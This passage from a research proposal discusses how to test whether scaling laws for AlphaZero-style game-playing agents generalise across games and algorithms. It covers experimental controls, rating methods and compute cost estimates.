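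AlphaZero would be the baseline. Gumbel AlphaZero randomly samples a few candidate moves, favouring those its network rates higher, and repeatedly drops the weaker half as it searches. It can learn from as few as two simulations per move, whereas AlphaZero's search isn't guaranteed to improve on its network's choices unless it tries every legal move. MuZero learns a network that predicts the next state of the game, then searches through those predictions instead of using the rules (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The fourth algorithm could be the search-free method of Boige and colleagues, which learns from the values of positions one move ahead.

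| Comparison | Result for generality | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Several sizes of one game, each with its own fitted slope | slopes agree, and small boards predict large ones | slope drifts as the board grows |
| Different games with retuned settings | exponents move together | exponents stay apart |
| Different algorithms on one game | parallel lines | lines that converge or cross |
| Games that fill and empty the board | larger networks help in both | larger networks still play worse on emptying boards after retuning |
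| Budgets beyond the fitted range | ratings fall within the forecast range | ratings fall outside it, even with well-tuned settings |

Retuning the settings for each game matters most when scaling exponents differ between games under fixed settings. If the exponents match after retuning, the original difference came from settings that suited one game better than another.

In the online post *Proposal*, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner suggested a related study of how well agents handle unfamiliar tasks. They would train agents with one algorithm while separately varying the size of the world, the available actions, the possible goals and the number of players. The main version would use XLand, a collection of simulated 3D games that DeepMind had not released. A less demanding version would use simple objects moving in two dimensions. They warned that covering every combination would take many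 experiments. The only earlier work they had found on problem size was Jones's.

Varying one kind of difficulty at a time would be useful in Hex too, because a wider board brings more legal moves, longer games and a larger network input all at once. An experiment could train agents on 9×9 boards that start with 32 stones in place, leaving 49 empty cells, as many as on an empty 7×7 board, but keeping the larger input. If perfect play on these boards took about as much compute as on 7×7, the number of empty cells would be a better measure of difficulty than board size.

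A similar change of rules could test whether emptying boards cause inverse scaling. If a player needed 10 seeds to win at Oware instead of 25, most games would end with over half the seeds still on the board. In Checkers, Neumann and Gros found that about half of games ended in a draw after 40 turns without a capture, often with only two or three kings moving around. Cutting that limit to 10 turns would remove many of these late positions. If larger networks then no longer played worse than smaller ones, that would support the explanation that the endings crowd out the openings. A replay buffer of fixed size would hold more of these shorter games, so it would have to shrink to keep the number of games constant.

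### What the partial attempts found

Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) came closest to running this grid in *MiniZero*. They used one codebase to train AlphaZero, MuZero and Gumbel versions of both on 9×9 Go and 8×8 Othello. AlphaZero and MuZero used 200 simulations per move, and the Gumbel versions used either 2 or 16.

AlphaZero and MuZero were about equally strong at Go, but AlphaZero was clearly stronger at Othello. Wu and colleagues suggest that Othello's frequent piece-flipping makes it harder for MuZero to learn how positions change. With the Gumbel versions, 16 simulations generally worked better than 2 in Go but no better in Othello, perhaps because Othello players have fewer legal moves.

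These results show that no single coefficient fits every pairing of game and algorithm, but they provide little evidence about exponents, because each algorithm had only one network design per game and so there was no frontier across network sizes. In Othello, Wu and colleagues gave AlphaZero and Gumbel AlphaZero the same training time. The Gumbel version with two simulations was slightly ahead for the first five hours, and the two finished at about the same strength. This could be an early sign of different slopes, or both algorithms might have been approaching the limit of the same small network.

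*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares six agents, including ordinary AlphaZero and several Gumbel variants, on chess and 9×9 Go with several search budgets. Extending the comparison to several network sizes and training budgets would give the compute-performance frontiers needed to test whether scaling laws hold across games and algorithms.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Pearce and Song recommend that scaling studies count all parameters and all compute, which matters even more when the algorithms differ. Wu and colleagues generated 2,000 games between rounds of training, then ran 200 training steps on 1,024 positions each. An Othello game lasts at most 60 moves, and a training step uses about three times as much compute per position as running the network once. Training therefore accounts for about 2.5% of the compute with 200 simulations per move, but about 72% with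 two simulations.

Leaving training steps out of the compute count, as Neumann and Gros did, would be harmless in AlphaZero but would omit most of the compute used by the two-simulation version. It would also distort the measured exponent if the number of simulations grew along the frontier. Going from 2 to 200 simulations multiplies self-play compute by 100 but total compute by only about 29, so, all else equal, a true exponent of 0.55 would appear as 0.40.

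Ratings also need a common procedure. Wu and colleagues gave every agent 400 simulations per move in the rating games, regardless of how many it had used in training. Researchers who swap settings between Hex and Connect Four could rate each agent twice at the same match temperature, once with the search settings from its training and once with common ones. This would separate the effect of the settings on learning from their effect on play, without extra training.

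Solvers can supply opponents that don't share the agents' weaknesses. Connect Four already has a set of solvers graded by strength. Hex could have graded opponents too, because MoHex can list the winning moves in a position. Each opponent would play a winning move with a set probability and a random move otherwise. Daliri describes MoHex's solver as perfect on 6×6 but only near-perfect on 8×8, while Jones treats MoHex as perfect up to 9×9. The experimenter should therefore check the Hex opponents on positions that the solver has fully solved.

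Each budget should also have its own training runs. Jones took many snapshots from each run, so one lucky run could raise several neighbouring points. Snapshots can also mislead when settings change during training. Wu and colleagues gradually raised the search from 2 to 200 simulations, with the same total number of simulations as a constant 16. In Othello, their Gumbel AlphaZero agent trailed the constant version for most of the run, then gained 276 Elo between steps 50,000 and 60,000. A snapshot from step 50,000 would badly understate what a run planned to end there could achieve, because that run would have increased its search sooner. Separate runs do use more compute, roughly twice as much in Porian and colleagues' experiments.

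Each point on the scaling curve needs several random seeds, with the same number at every budget. Otherwise, a frontier drawn through the best result at each budget will be biased in favour of budgets with more runs.

Finally, researchers should publish the fitted law and the range of its forecast before starting the large runs. They should give the constants unrounded, since Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding had noticeably biased predictions from the 2022 language-model law. The range matters because extrapolation magnifies noise. In the example with seven budgets and 50 Elo of noise per point, the standard error of a forecast is about 71 points at ten times the largest budget and 85 at a hundred times. A miss of 80 points, like those in Starpilot and Craftax, would be unremarkable. With 15 Elo of noise, the standard error at a hundred times the largest budget would be about 26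 points, and the same miss would be strong evidence against the law.

### What the experiments would cost

Testing each combination of game and recipe at seven compute budgets, with five network sizes and four seeds, would take 140 runs. Most of these would be small, and together they would use as much compute as 29 runs at the largest budget, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs if that budget is 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

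Jones's fitted law implies that his fastest 9×9 run used about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs in just under three hours. At that rate, one combination would take about 66 GPU-hours and all four would take about 270. Small networks use a GPU less efficiently, so 800 GPU-hours is a safer estimate, which is somewhat more than Jones's whole study took. Braun rented consumer GPUs for his chess system at about nine cents an hour. At that price, the GPU time for the swap would cost less than $100, and the programming would cost more than that.

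The wider grid needs far more compute. Wu and colleagues trained AlphaZero on Othello for 300 rounds using four older GPUs. Each round took about 379 seconds, so a full run took about 126 GPU-hours. Gumbel AlphaZero needed about 14 GPU-hours with 16 simulations and about 8 GPU-hours with two. A frontier that takes 29 times the compute of one AlphaZero run would need about 3,700 GPU-hours.

Retuning takes more compute. A full grid like that of Zheng and colleagues needs 980 runs per budget instead of 20, so repeating it at every budget would take about 180,000 GPU-hours for a single game and algorithm. A more practical approach is to tune at small budgets, extrapolate the best settings and check them once at a larger budget. Porian and colleagues found that a sweep of this kind used about as much compute as fitting one scaling law, so retuning this way would bring the total for a frontier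 to about 7,400 GPU-hours.

Six games and four algorithms, each with fixed and retuned settings, would then take about 270,000 GPU-hours, or $24,000 at Braun's price. Algorithms that need less compute would lower this rough estimate, and larger boards would raise it. Khatri and colleagues used more GPU-hours than this on recipes for language models, so a large laboratory could easily run the full grid. A smaller group could start with two games and two algorithms, which would take about 44,000 GPU-hours.

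### What full-size games rule out

Chess and 19×19 Go have no perfect solver, so nobody can build a ladder of graded opponents for them that ends in perfect play.

Other experiments would need too much compute. As Daliri notes, AlphaZero's Go training used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips for days. Measuring a frontier up to that budget would take as much compute as 29 such runs, even before any retuning. Zheng and colleagues faced the same problem with much smaller agents. They had enough compute to test only one configuration at their largest budget, which left the cause of the shortfall unclear.

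Experiments in full-size games would therefore be better with a smaller maximum training budget. For example, a researcher could fit the law to chess agents trained on up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, then spend the remaining compute testing its forecast at 10¹⁸ FLOPs with several network sizes, settings and seeds. These agents would be far weaker than the best chess programs, but their results could show whether the forecast had failed and whether better settings would have prevented the failure.

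Go allows one more test because it can be played on boards of different sizes. A law fitted to boards from 5×5 to 9×9 could be used to predict the frontier on 13×13, where training needs much less compute than on 19×19. Random play would have to be the zero point for the ratings, since there is no perfect player to use instead. Chess has no standard series of smaller boards, so a similar test would need invented variants, and any difference between them could come from the changed rules as easily as from the board size.
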